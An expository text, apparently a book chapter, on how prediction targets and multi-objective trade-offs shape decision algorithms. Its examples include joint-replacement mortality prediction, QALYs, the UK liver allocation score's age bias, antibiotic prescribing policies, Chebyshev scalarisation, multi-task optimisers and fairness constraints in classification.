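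The data came from a 20 percent sample of patients in Medicare, the American public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. Of the 98,090 patients who had a joint replaced in 2010, 4.2 percent died between one and twelve months after the operation. That is about the normal death rate for Medicare patients, so the average operation was not futile, but the risk varied widely between patients. A model was trained on 65,395 of them, using 3,305 variables from their insurance claims, and then used to rank the rest by risk. Among the riskiest 1 percent, 43.5 percent died in the same period, according to the paper's table. The text gives 56 percent, but the lower figure fits better with the number of futile operations in the table.

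The researchers then simulated giving the operations of the riskiest 10 percent to eligible patients who had not had surgery. Across all of Medicare, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million to people who would live to benefit. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, object that for every futile operation avoided, almost four people would lose their operation because of a wrong prediction. But the number of operations stays the same in the simulation, so someone else with a painful joint gets treated for each person who has to wait. The ratio also depends on the cut-off. For the riskiest 1 percent, the table implies about 1.5 postponed operations for each futile one avoided, and Wang and colleagues accept that their objection is weaker if the algorithm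 affects only this group.

Their other objection is harder to answer. The label treats everyone who survives twelve months as benefiting equally, but patients recover at different speeds and value the operation differently. Someone in severe pain might accept a high risk of dying within the year for a chance of walking comfortably, and the algorithm cannot take that preference into account. Kleinberg and colleagues did check whether the riskiest patients stood to gain more than others, and found that both groups had about as many doctor's visits, physical therapy sessions and joint injections for their pain. But these are records of care received, which can badly misrepresent need, as the health-cost algorithm shows.

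Researchers still use this kind of target. *Advancing preoperative planning technology in total joint arthroplasty* (King, Joachim and colleagues, 2026) presents a machine-learning calculator that estimates one-year mortality risk for joint-replacement patients.

### Quality-adjusted life years

Health economists' standard measure for combining length of life and suffering is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. They multiply each year of life by a weight for the person's health during it. Full health has a weight of 1, and a state as bad as being dead has a weight of 0. The weights usually come from surveys. If people would give up four out of ten years with a condition to spend the other six in full health, the condition gets a weight of 0.6.

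Suppose life with a badly arthritic hip has a weight of 0.6. Surgery lowers it to 0.4 for a six-month recovery and then raises it to 0.8. With these invented weights, the net benefit of surgery depends on how long the patient lives.

| Patient lives for | QALYs without surgery | QALYs with surgery | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 1 year | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 | 0 |
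| 10 years | 10 × 0.6 = 6.0 | 0.5 × 0.4 + 9.5 × 0.8 = 7.8 | 1.8 |

With these weights, the operation gives a net gain in QALYs only if the patient lives more than a year, the same threshold as in the joint-replacement study. The QALY gain also captures differences that the yes-or-no label leaves out. A patient who lives thirteen months and one who lives ten years have the same label, but the first gains less than 0.02 QALYs and the second gains 1.8. If the operation costs 15,000 dollars, the second patient's gain costs about 8,300 dollars per QALY.

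The main objection to maximising QALYs is that it treats a disabled person's life as worth less. For example, two people might need the same liver, and each would live ten more years with it, one in full health and the other with an unrelated permanent disability weighted at 0.7. The transplant would produce 10 QALYs for the first person and 7 for the second, so a system that maximises QALYs would give the liver to the first. Critics also say that the weights often come from people who have never lived with the condition and may imagine it as worse than it is.

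Defenders reply that the weights describe states of health and do not measure the worth of people. They also point out that weights below 1 benefit disabled people when a treatment could relieve their disability, because with a weight of 1, curing the disability would add nothing to the score. This is a good reason to have weights, but it doesn't help the disabled person who needs a liver. It would help to count every added year of life as a full year for everyone and use the weights only for improvements in health. Both people would then gain 10. But a drug that extends life in severe pain would score as well as one that extends it in comfort.

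There is a similar dispute about age. A year counts equally at any age in QALYs, but a young person usually has more years to gain, so life-saving treatment tends to go to the young. Some people consider this unfair to older patients. Others reply that a 70-year-old has already had the years that a 30-year-old stands to lose, so favouring the younger person makes their lifetimes more equal.

### The five-year limit in the UK liver score

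Since 2018, the United Kingdom has used a Transplant Benefit Score to decide who is offered many of its donated livers. In principle, the score favours the young, because it compares how long each patient would live with the available liver and without a transplant. The patient with the largest difference gets the first offer. In practice it has done the opposite, as Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*

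The cause is the training target, which was survival over only five years because the developers had no data for longer periods. An example with invented numbers shows the effect.

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Years alive out of the next five, with transplant | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Years alive out of the next five, without | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Benefit over five years | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Total remaining years, with transplant | 35 | 12 |
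| Total remaining years, without | 6 | 1.5 |
| Benefit over a lifetime | 29 | 10.5 |

The younger patient gains far more life but gets a third of the score. About 85 percent of transplant patients survive five years, so the predicted figure with a transplant is close to 4.5 years for most groups. The score therefore depends almost entirely on how long a patient would survive without one, which tends to be longer for younger patients. Narayanan and colleagues find this ironic because predicting survival after the transplant was supposed to be the new system's main advantage over the old one.

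A patient group warned in 2015, three years before the system began, that a five-year cap would understate what younger patients stood to gain. In 2023 a liver specialist told the *Financial Times* that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were, and a 2024 study in *The Lancet* confirmed a severe bias against younger patients. The first version of the score also predicted that patients with cancer would live longer than otherwise identical patients without it, and for three years patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. A 2022 revision corrected the cancer problem but kept the five-year cap.

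The system has still saved more lives than the one it replaced, according to follow-up studies that Narayanan and colleagues cite. This may be because it identifies urgent cases better, or because allocation changed from regional to national at the same time.

A longer horizon would help younger patients but would need forecasts over decades. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier proposal to allocate kidneys by years of life gained, which failed partly because its predictions were poor. In 32 percent of comparisons between two patients, the model predicted a shorter survival time for the one who lived longer. Another option is to keep the five-year target and constrain the age distribution of liver recipients. Someone would then have to decide the right distribution, which the five-year limit settled without open debate.

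The Liver Advisory Group, which meets every six months, decides whether to change the score. When Narayanan and colleagues wrote, the group had not published the minutes of its May 2024 meeting, and they could not tell whether it was considering the age problem. Their criticism applies to the 2022 version, which the group may have revised since.

### How far a better target can help

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude from the health-cost case that developers can fix label bias by choosing better labels. Wang and colleagues are much less hopeful about predictive optimization, their term for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then use the prediction to make decisions about that person. They examined eight important examples, including tools for bail, hiring and lending, and found at least partial evidence of the same seven faults in each. They conclude that such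 systems are illegitimate unless the developers can show otherwise.

One of the seven faults is the gap between the target and the aim, which they think will always exist to some extent. Another is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. For example, even with a perfect forecast of who will be sickest, a hospital would not know whom the extra-help programme would help most, because an extra nurse may not be able to help some very sick patients. To find out, the hospital would have to compare similar patients with and without the programme.

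Wang and colleagues suggest alternatives, including lotteries among everyone who meets a minimum standard and priority categories that the public can debate. In the early months of COVID-19 vaccination, American authorities gave health workers high priority, partly because of their risk and partly to recognize the danger they had faced. A system trained only to predict deaths would not have accounted for the second reason.

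Categories rely on proxies too. The vaccine queue used age to represent the risk of death, and any age limit will put some healthy older people ahead of frail younger ones. The gap between a prediction system's target and its aim is therefore a reason to compare the system with the available alternatives, and the size of the gap matters. An 84 percent reduction in the excess illness among Black patients is a big improvement, even though 16 percent remains.

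The four researchers behind this critique also analysed the liver score. They are more sympathetic to prediction there because livers are scarce, doctors must allocate them quickly, and medical outcomes are easier to forecast than crime. They want the health service to correct the algorithm's age bias, and the public to have a say in whether years of life gained should decide who receives a liver. They do not call for abandoning the algorithm.

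## Weighted sums and the set of best trade-offs

Once each aim has a recorded number, engineers still have to train a system on several numbers at once. The usual method is a weighted sum like the one in the payoff function, but applied to losses. If f₁ to fₘ are the losses for the different aims, training minimises

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + ... + wₘfₘ

where the weights are positive and add up to 1. Any solution that minimises this sum is Pareto-optimal. If another solution were better on one loss and no worse on the rest, its sum would be lower still, so the original could not have been the minimum. Training with many sets of weights therefore gives a range of Pareto-optimal solutions.

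### What a weight means for an antibiotic

The reward that Boominathan and colleagues use, ω·Y + (1 − ω)·(1 − C), gives a drug ω points for working and 1 − ω for being narrow. Suppose a narrow drug has a 0.80 chance of working for a patient and a broad drug has a 0.94 chance. The expected rewards are:

- narrow drug: 0.80ω + (1 − ω) = 1 − 0.20ω
- broad drug: 0.94ω

They are equal when 1 = 1.14ω, or ω ≈ 0.877. The policy prescribes the narrow drug below that value and the broad drug above it.

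How much emphasis a weight of 0.877 puts on curing the patient depends on the units. The ratio ω/(1 − ω) is the number of extra broad prescriptions that the policy allows to prevent one ineffective treatment, and here it is about 7. Equal weights of 0.5 would allow only one, so the policy would choose a broad drug only if it was certain to work and the narrow one was certain to fail. Boominathan and colleagues report results for ω between 0.85 and 1. At 0.85, a broad drug has to raise the chance of success by about 18 percentage points before the policy chooses it, and at 0.95 by about 5.

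### Three ways to learn the policies

The study used 15,806 specimens from 13,682 women treated for uncomplicated urinary infections at two Boston hospitals between 2007 and 2016. Each woman received either a narrow-spectrum drug (nitrofurantoin or trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole) or a broad-spectrum one (ciprofloxacin or levofloxacin). The researchers compared three methods, training their policies on the 11,865 specimens from 2007 to 2013 and testing them on the 3,941 from 2014 to 2016.

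**Thresholding** uses a separate model for each drug to estimate the chance that the drug will work. The policy picks a narrow drug if one clears its cut-off and a broad drug otherwise. If none of the four drugs clears its cut-off, the policy defaults to nitrofurantoin. The researchers tried 1,331 combinations of cut-offs and, for each of several caps on broad prescribing, kept the combination that treated the most infections effectively. The method is easy to explain to a doctor, but it discards information, because a drug that barely clears its cut-off counts the same as one that is almost certain to work.

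**Expected reward maximisation** uses the same kind of predictive models but puts their probabilities straight into the reward formula and picks the drug with the highest result. Changing ω changes the choice of drug without retraining. Applying the priorities after training also worked better in the X-ray tests by Autor and colleagues.

**Direct policy optimisation** skips the predictions. A linear model scores each drug, and the policy picks the one with the highest score. The aim is to maximise the chosen drug's reward, but that reward changes only when the top-scoring drug changes, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training. Boominathan and colleagues therefore minimise a smooth substitute, −Σ r(a)·log p(a), where r(a) is the reward that drug a would have earned for the patient and p(a) is the drug's score converted into a share between 0 and 1. Minimising it raises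 the shares of drugs with high rewards. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, it leads to the same choices as maximising the true expected reward.

The direct method suits problems in which outcomes are hard to predict but the right choice is simple. In a simulation of such a problem, it came close to the best possible policy with far less data than the method that predicted outcomes first. The direct method can also easily include an option to leave a case to the doctor. The researchers gave this option the reward of whatever the doctor had prescribed, plus a small bonus. As they raised the bonus, the policy made the choice for fewer patients, and a larger share of those were patients for whom doctors had chosen badly.

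### The results for antibiotics

The table compares the policies with the doctors on the test specimens. Boominathan and colleagues report two policies from each method, one with broad prescribing at or slightly below the doctors' level and one with almost none. The row for giving everyone nitrofurantoin follows from the resistance rate in their data.

| Policy | Ineffective treatment | Broad prescriptions |
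|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 11.9% | 33.6% |
| Thresholding, more broad drugs | 8.9% | 33.1% |
| Expected reward, more broad drugs | 9.0% | 28.2% |
| Direct, more broad drugs | 8.9% | 30.4% |
| Thresholding, few broad drugs | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Expected reward, few broad drugs | 10.8% | 1.0% |
| Direct, few broad drugs | 10.7% | 0.9% |
| Nitrofurantoin for everyone | 11.0% | 0% |

All six learned policies beat the doctors on both measures, and the three methods performed about equally well. The researchers also tested an earlier approach that trains on effectiveness alone and picks the drug with the lowest predicted resistance. As expected, it chose broad drugs for almost everyone. The rate of ineffective treatment was very low, but the researchers considered the policy useless in practice.

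The near-elimination of broad drugs is only weak evidence that the models help, because giving every patient nitrofurantoin would also have beaten the doctors on both measures. The learned policies improve on that rule by at most 0.3 percentage points. The models are more useful when the policy may prescribe some broad drugs. Giving ciprofloxacin to a random 28.2 percent of patients and nitrofurantoin to the rest would leave about 9.7 percent with an ineffective drug, compared with 9.0 percent under the expected-reward policy. Choosing who gets the broad drug therefore prevents about seven ineffective treatments per 1,000 patients. A larger gain is unlikely because the models' predictions are weak. They scored between 0.56 and 0.64 at ranking patients by whether a drug would work, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

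The doctors don't seem to have matched drugs to bacteria much better than chance. If they had prescribed the four drugs at random in the same proportions, about 12.2 percent of treatments would have been ineffective, compared with the actual 11.9 percent. Much of their disadvantage comes from trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which they gave to 32.0 percent of patients although 19.6 percent of the infections were resistant to it. But they were already changing their habits, and nitrofurantoin's share of prescriptions rose from 15.9 percent in the training years to 34.5 percent in the test years.

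In these retrospective comparisons, no doctor prescribed from the learned policies, and a laboratory result stands in for the patient's recovery. Doctors may also have considered factors that neither column measures, such as an allergy or an earlier bad reaction to a drug, so omitted payoff bias remains possible even though the learned policies do better in both columns.

### Trade-offs that no weights select

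Some Pareto-optimal options do not maximize any weighted sum of the objectives. Suppose a patient can take a strong painkiller, a mild one or nothing. The strong drug removes all the pain but leaves the patient too drowsy to do anything. Taking nothing leaves the patient alert but in full pain, and the mild drug gives a little of both benefits. The table scores each option from 0 to 1, where higher is better, and w is the weight on pain relief.

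| Option | Pain relief | Alertness | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong drug | 1 | 0 | w |
| No drug | 0 | 1 | 1 − w |
| Mild drug | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

No option dominates the mild drug, since the strong drug is worse for alertness and no drug is worse for pain. But the other two options score w and 1 − w, and at least one of these is always 0.5 or more, so the mild drug, which scores 0.4, is never chosen. At w = 0.5 the other two options tie, and a slight change in w switches the choice from one to the other.

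On a graph of the two scores, the mild drug lies behind the straight line joining the strong drug to no drug. A weighted sum can select only points on the outer edge, where the front bulges outwards. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of training methods for several objectives, notes that if a front bends inwards along its whole length, a weighted sum finds only its two ends. Trying more weights does not help. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), which compares methods for designing physical structures, found that the quality of weighted-sum results depended heavily on the front's shape, and that extra samples could not fix this.

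In the invented example for 1,000 patients, each of the three antibiotic policies on the front can be selected by some choice of weights. Policy B leaves 110 infections untreated with 300 broad prescriptions. A random mix of the all-narrow and all-broad policies with the same number of broad prescriptions would leave 155 untreated, so B lies on the outer edge and some weights select it. If B had left 170 untreated, neither of the other two policies would dominate it, but no weights would select it.

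### Chebyshev scalarisation and the coin toss

Chebyshev scalarisation, which many papers spell "Tchebycheff", can select the mild drug. It starts from an ideal point, usually the best value that each objective could reach on its own. For each option, it multiplies the shortfall on each objective by a weight and keeps only the largest result. It then picks the option for which this largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With losses, where lower is better, the rule is

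minimise max over i of αᵢ(fᵢ − zᵢ*)

where zᵢ* is the ideal value of loss i and αᵢ is its weight.

In the painkiller example, the ideal point is (1, 1). The strong drug falls short by 0 on pain relief and 1 on alertness, taking no drug falls short by 1 and 0, and the mild drug falls short by 0.6 on each. With equal weights, their largest weighted shortfalls are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, so the method selects the mild drug, which has the smallest. It does so for any weight on pain relief between 0.375 and 0.625, and outside this range it selects either the strong drug or no drug.

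Varying the weights lets Chebyshev scalarisation reach every point on the front, whatever its shape. It can also select an option even when another is better on some objectives and no worse on the rest. A second mild drug that scored 0.4 for pain relief and 0.5 for alertness would dominate the original, but with equal weights the two would tie, because the largest shortfall of each is 0.6, on pain relief. Chen and colleagues state that an option can be optimal for some set of Chebyshev weights if and only if no other option is strictly better on every objective.

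The method is also harder to train with. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that each training step follows the slope of only the objective that is currently worst. When another objective becomes the worst, training changes direction abruptly. Chen and colleagues report that this slows progress, so halving the error can take about four times as many steps. Smoothed versions of the maximum reduce the problem. In *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies that take preferences as an input, a smoothed version gave the most robust results on fronts that bent sharply inwards. The ideal point was unknown there, so the researchers had to estimate it during training.

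Randomising between options can also deal with a front that bends inwards. If a coin toss decides between the strong drug and no drug, the average outcome is (0.5, 0.5), which is better on both measures than the mild drug's (0.4, 0.4). In general, randomising between two options can achieve any average on the straight line between them. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, propose this as a remedy for weighted sums. They choose at random between two trained networks for each case, which fills in the parts of the front that bend inwards.

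Whether the average is the right thing to compare depends on the aim. Resistance depends on the total number of broad prescriptions across a population, so a health authority trying to limit it can judge a policy by its average, even if treatment varies at random between patients. But a patient whose painkiller is chosen by coin toss gets either complete relief and no alertness or the reverse, never the average of (0.5, 0.5). If she values a combination of the two, say relief multiplied by alertness, the mild drug is worth 0.16 to her and either result of the toss is worth 0. Randomising also treats identical patients differently, which a doctor may find hard to defend to the patient who got the worse outcome.

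### Caps instead of weights

The epsilon-constraint method optimises one objective and sets a limit on each of the others. In the painkiller example, a patient could ask for the most pain relief with an alertness of at least 0.3. The strong drug fails to meet this limit, and taking nothing meets it but gives no relief, so the method selects the mild drug. Like Chebyshev scalarisation, the method can reach points in a dent of the front. The thresholding method for antibiotics is in effect an example, since it looks for the most effective policy within each cap on broad prescriptions.

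However, a limit can be impossible to meet. If an authority allowed at most 50 untreated infections and 500 broad prescriptions per 1,000 patients, no policy in the invented example would qualify, and the method would return nothing. Liu and Vicente (2021), in *The stochastic multi-gradient algorithm for multi-objective optimization*, list this among the drawbacks of choosing parameters in advance. Weights always produce an answer, but Liu and Vicente note that evenly spaced weights often give unevenly spaced points, even on a front that bulges outwards. A decision-maker might then see ten nearly identical policies and none in the region that matters to her.

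### Improving every objective at once

Training on a weighted sum of losses can lower the sum while raising one of the losses. Multiple-gradient descent avoids this by searching at each step for a change to the model that lowers every loss.

Suppose a model has two adjustable numbers. The gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss rises as each number increases. Suppose the gradient is (5, −3) for a loss measuring ineffective treatment and (0, 2) for a loss measuring side effects. Training on the plain sum of the two losses adds these gradients to get (5, −1) and moves the model's numbers in the opposite direction, (−5, 1). The ineffective-treatment loss then changes at a rate of 5 × (−5) + (−3) × 1 = −28, so it falls. But the side-effects loss changes at a rate of 0 × (−5) + 2 × 1 = +2, so it gets worse.

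Multiple-gradient descent finds the shortest weighted average of the two gradients. Here the shortest is (1, 1), with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Moving along (−1, −1) lowers both losses at a rate of 2, so (−1, −1) is a common descent direction. The method recalculates the weights at every step and stops when the shortest average is zero, because no small change can then improve every loss.

Nobody chooses where on the front the algorithm stops, because the weights of 0.2 and 0.8 come from the slopes of the losses, not from how bad a doctor thinks side effects are. Liu and Vicente acknowledge that the user does not know which point the algorithm will reach, so they propose a version that keeps a list of solutions. It runs a few steps from each solution, adds the results to the list and deletes any solution that another dominates. Over time the list approximates the whole front, and the decision-maker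 can choose from it.

### One network for every set of weights

Training a separate model for each set of weights takes a lot of computation if the models are large. Engineers can instead train one network that takes the weights as an extra input. During training, they draw weights at random, give them to the network together with each case, and calculate the loss with those weights. The network can then produce a decision for any weights the user enters. A related design uses a hypernetwork, which takes the weights and generates the parameters of a second network that makes the decisions.

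A doctor could then raise the weight on effectiveness for a pregnant patient and see whether the recommendation changes. The doctor would still have to know what weight to enter, from past decisions or structured questions.

A network of this kind can learn from weighted sums or from methods that also reach the dents in the front. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) compares the two in an experiment on reducing bias on Adult, a standard dataset. Exact Pareto search, which does not depend on the front's shape, gave a front much like that of the weighted sum. It covered much of the front with fewer sets of weights, but it guaranteed optimality only on the training data.

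Súkeník and Lampert prove that with enough data, every truly Pareto-optimal trade-off has a close match among those that look Pareto-optimal in training. But some models on the training front can be far from the true front, so engineers should test the whole set on new cases and remove the dominated models before showing anyone the options.

### Do specialised optimisers beat a weighted sum?

Multiple-gradient descent is one of many specialised optimisers that adjust the balance between losses during training. Others remove the part of one gradient that conflicts with another, or rescale the losses so that none dominates. Researchers developed most of these optimisers for multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks, such as labelling the objects in a street scene and estimating their distance. The papers that introduced them usually reported better results than a weighted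 sum gave.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, tested this claim by comparing specialised optimisers with the simplest weighted sum, in which every task has the same weight. They added standard techniques against overfitting, such as stopping training early, and ran all the methods under the same conditions. The tests covered overlapping handwritten digits, 40 attributes of celebrity faces, street scenes, and sets of 10 and 50 simulated robot tasks. No specialised optimiser consistently beat the plain sum, and many were far slower because they compute a separate gradient for each task. One of them, PCGrad, took roughly 35 times as long on the faces. On the 50 robot tasks, the plain sum took about 15 hours, while three of the optimisers took more than a week.

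Kurin and colleagues suggest that the optimisers looked better because they reduce overfitting. Multiple-gradient descent, for instance, can stop wherever two gradients point in opposite directions, often before it has minimised the total loss. This has much the same effect as stopping training early, which requires no extra computation. The researchers present this as only a partial explanation and accept that the plain sum may do worse in settings they did not test.

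Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, compared the optimisers with tuned weighted sums. In their main experiments, they trained each small model to translate from English into two languages. To trace the front for each language pair, they trained 54 models, using nine sets of weights and six learning rates. For French with Chinese and French with German, every specialised optimiser's results lay on the front that the weighted sums had traced. In most runs, the optimisers barely changed the weights they were supposed to adjust.

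With French and Romanian, one weighted sum did better than every optimiser on new text in both languages. Romanian had only about 610,000 training examples and French had 41 million. The best weights were about 0.3 and 0.7, while the optimisers stayed close to equal weights. Xin and colleagues also found that the extra computing power was better used to train a larger model. A model with four times as many layers trained slightly faster than the small model did with multiple-gradient descent, and larger models improved both languages together.

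Their results also show why the published comparisons disagree. On the celebrity faces, different papers had reported average errors for multiple-gradient descent from 8.25 to 10.82 percent, a far wider range than the differences between methods. The ranking also depends on the evaluator's priorities. One optimiser ranked above two others when French counted for 90 percent of the score and below them when the languages counted equally, because each had reached a different part of the same front. A claim that one optimiser is better than another therefore often depends on an unstated payoff function.

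Hu and colleagues replied with a proof that weighted sums can miss some of the best trade-offs. They studied linear networks too small to fit every task, so that the tasks compete for capacity. The achievable results in these networks form several curved surfaces, and a balanced solution can lie in a valley where two surfaces meet, where no choice of weights will select it. Weighted sums reach the whole front only if the tasks are compatible in a specific sense, and under a simple random model the chance of this shrinks very quickly as the number of tasks grows.

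They also tested the result on robot data, using a very small network to predict three forces. They trained 100,000 models with random weights, and nearly all did well on one or two of the forces at the expense of the rest. Two versions of multiple-gradient descent found balanced solutions in the empty middle of the front.

Hu and colleagues say they don't aim to refute the earlier experiments. Their proof covers linear networks at two extremes of size, and they note that there is no trade-off in a network large enough to fit every task. That may be why the limit rarely shows up in large models. But spare capacity helps only when the tasks compete for it. It can't resolve a conflict between the aims themselves, such as wanting a drug to be both broad and narrow.

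More recent work suggests that the answer depends on how strongly the tasks conflict. In *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, Gama and Grassi (2025) tested 16 methods, including equal weights. When the two tasks were similar, most of the optimisers settled on weights near 0.5 each, so equal weights did just as well. They then made a street-scene problem harder in stages. An optimiser outperformed equal weights only after they added a third task, and the gap grew when they raised the number of object types from 7 to 19. This is evidence against equal weights more than against weighted sums, since they also found that well-chosen fixed weights could compete with the optimisers.

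The shape of the front also matters, and two papers from 2026 describe cases where a weighted sum loses little or nothing. *SURF* (2026) shows that some problems that look irregular in terms of the model's internal numbers have a simpler underlying form, which lets varying the weights reach the entire front. *Harmony Harness* (2026) uses a Chebyshev method to improve the software that surrounds AI agents, and notes that reaching the dents in a front matters only if the objectives conflict. On one of its benchmarks, the early front held two options, and by the last round a single option was best on both objectives.

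The main practical difficulty with weighted sums is that finding good weights takes a lot of computation. Xin and colleagues call their own search computationally prohibitive, and *AutoScale* (2025) proposes a way to find the weights within a single training run. Such methods are designed to find weights that make a network perform well across its tasks. For an antibiotic policy, ω also expresses how many broad prescriptions are worth one cured infection, which can't be determined by measuring the training process.

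## Fairness as a constraint on learning

To include fairness in a weighted sum, someone has to decide how many extra errors to accept for narrowing a gap between groups by one percentage point. Many methods avoid this by minimising errors while capping the gap. The designers still have to choose which gap to cap, and the same system can be fair by one common measure and unfair by another.

### Four definitions and one table

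Suppose a health system offers nurse support to patients likely to have a medical emergency in the next year. A model gives each patient a score R, the estimated probability of an emergency, and the health system enrols everyone who scores above 0.5. This cutoff minimises wrong decisions when a wasted place counts as much as a missed emergency. The table gives invented figures for 100 urban and 100 rural patients. Rural patients have less information in their medical records, so fewer of them get a high score.

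| Score | Decision | Urban, emergency | Urban, no emergency | Rural, emergency | Rural, no emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Enrol | 36 | 9 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.4 | Don't enrol | 2 | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| 0.2 | Don't enrol | 10 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | | 48 | 52 | 40 | 60 |

In the formulas below, Ŷ = 1 means the patient gets a place, Y = 1 means the patient has an emergency, and A is the patient's group.

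Demographic parity requires the same share of each group to get a place, so P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) must be equal for every group a. Here the shares are 45 percent for the urban group and 25 percent for the rural group. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) relates this definition to an American employment guideline under which each group's share must be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. The rural share is 56 percent of the urban share, which is below that threshold.

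Equal opportunity applies only to patients who go on to have an emergency, and requires P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) to be the same for urban and rural patients. The programme gives places to 36 of 48 such urban patients (75 percent) and 20 of 40 such rural patients (50 percent). Equalised odds also requires equal rates among patients who have no emergency. Of these, 9 of 52 urban patients (17 percent) and 5 of 60 rural patients (8 percent) get a place, so the programme meets neither criterion.

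In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed these two definitions because they found demographic parity flawed. A lender could satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully among applicants from one group and at random from another, as long as it approved the same share of each. If the groups repay at different rates, even a perfect prediction of repayment would violate it.

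Calibration concerns a model's scores rather than the decisions based on them. It requires P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r, so that a score of 0.8 means an 80 percent chance in every group. The model meets this requirement at each score, since 36 of 45 and 20 of 25 are both 80 percent. A developer could truthfully call it equally reliable for both groups even though it misses half of rural emergencies and a quarter of urban ones. When groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, some conflict between calibration and equal error rates is usually unavoidable.

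All four definitions use only scores or decisions, outcomes and group membership. Hardt and colleagues construct two situations in which these statistics are identical. In one, the best score uses a feature such as the language a person speaks at home, which helps prediction only because it indicates the person's group. In the other, the score uses income, which directly affects whether the person repays. Most people would judge the two situations differently, but no test based on these statistics can tell them apart. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend using their definitions to find possible problems, not to certify that a system is fair.

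### Pricing the violations

With a cap on demographic parity, the training problem is:

minimise P(Ŷ ≠ Y) subject to |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1)| ≤ ε for every group a

Here ε is the largest allowed difference between a group's enrolment rate and the overall rate. An ordinary training algorithm can't handle such a condition, because whether one patient's decision is acceptable depends on everyone else's. Agarwal and colleagues get around this by turning the cap into a series of ordinary training problems. They give each constraint a Lagrange multiplier, a price for breaking it, and minimise

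error + Σ λₖ × (size of gap k − ε)

They treat this as a game. One player chooses classifiers to make the total small, and the other chooses prices, up to a fixed budget B, to make it large. Each round has four steps:

1. Set the prices according to how far earlier classifiers broke each constraint.
2. Convert the prices into a weight for each training example.
3. Train an ordinary classifier on the weighted examples.
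4. Average it with all the earlier classifiers, and stop if neither player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy.

For example, in the nurse programme, let ε be 2 percentage points and B be 1, and suppose the records include addresses, so that a classifier can distinguish urban from rural patients. The Lagrange multipliers all start equal and cancel out, so the first classifier is the unconstrained one. It enrols 35 percent of patients overall, 45 percent of urban patients and 25 percent of rural patients. Each group's rate is 10 points from the overall rate, which is 8 points over the limit.

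There are four constraints, since each group could be too far above or too far below the overall rate. For each constraint, the algorithm multiplies the excess over the limit by a step size, here 4, and adds the result to a running total θ. The two broken constraints get θ = 4 × 0.08 = 0.32. The other two are 12 points below their limits and get −0.48. The formula λₖ = B·exp(θₖ)/(1 + Σ exp(θ)) gives a weight of 0.276 for each broken constraint and 0.124 for each of the others. The difference is 0.152, and dividing it by each group's share of the patients, 0.5, gives about 0.30. The algorithm adds this amount to the loss for enrolling an urban patient and subtracts it from the loss for enrolling a rural patient.

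| Training example | Cost of enrolling | Cost of not enrolling | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban, emergency | 0.30 | 1 | Enrol | 0.70 |
| Urban, no emergency | 1.30 | 0 | Don't enrol | 1.30 |
| Rural, emergency | −0.30 | 1 | Enrol | 1.30 |
| Rural, no emergency | 0.70 | 0 | Don't enrol | 0.70 |

Each patient's weight is the difference between the two costs. Among rural patients who score 0.4, the 10 with emergencies now have a total weight of 13 and the 15 without have a total weight of 10.5, so the retrained classifier enrols all 25. No other decision changes. Rural enrolment rises to 50 percent, slightly above the urban rate, and the price falls to about 0.23 and then to 0.15. Once the price is below 0.20, the classifier again stops enrolling the rural patients who score 0.4.

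The algorithm keeps moving between these two classifiers, and the average settles at 64 percent of the second and 36 percent of the first. For each case, the system picks one at random in those proportions, so a rural patient who scores 0.4 has a 64 percent chance of a place. Enrolment is then 45 percent for urban patients and 41 percent for rural ones, each 2 points from the overall rate. The number of correct decisions falls from 154 to an average of 150.8.

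The method works with any classifier that accepts weighted examples, and it requires data on people's groups only during training. It can't enforce calibration, because calibration is defined over people with the same score, and which people share a score changes whenever the classifier does. Its guarantees are looser for small groups, whose rates are harder to estimate. Where choosing randomly among classifiers is unacceptable, engineers can try a grid of penalty weights and choose the best single classifier. That is practical for two groups, but with four groups and equalised odds the grid has six dimensions.

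Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four datasets of 7,918 to 60,420 people, covering income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations. It matched or beat earlier methods, within statistical uncertainty. Most of the methods removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, although errors rose more on the Dutch occupation data.

### Different thresholds for different groups

Hardt and colleagues enforce fairness after training, without changing the model. They choose a separate score threshold for each group so that the decisions meet the fairness definition with as little loss as possible.

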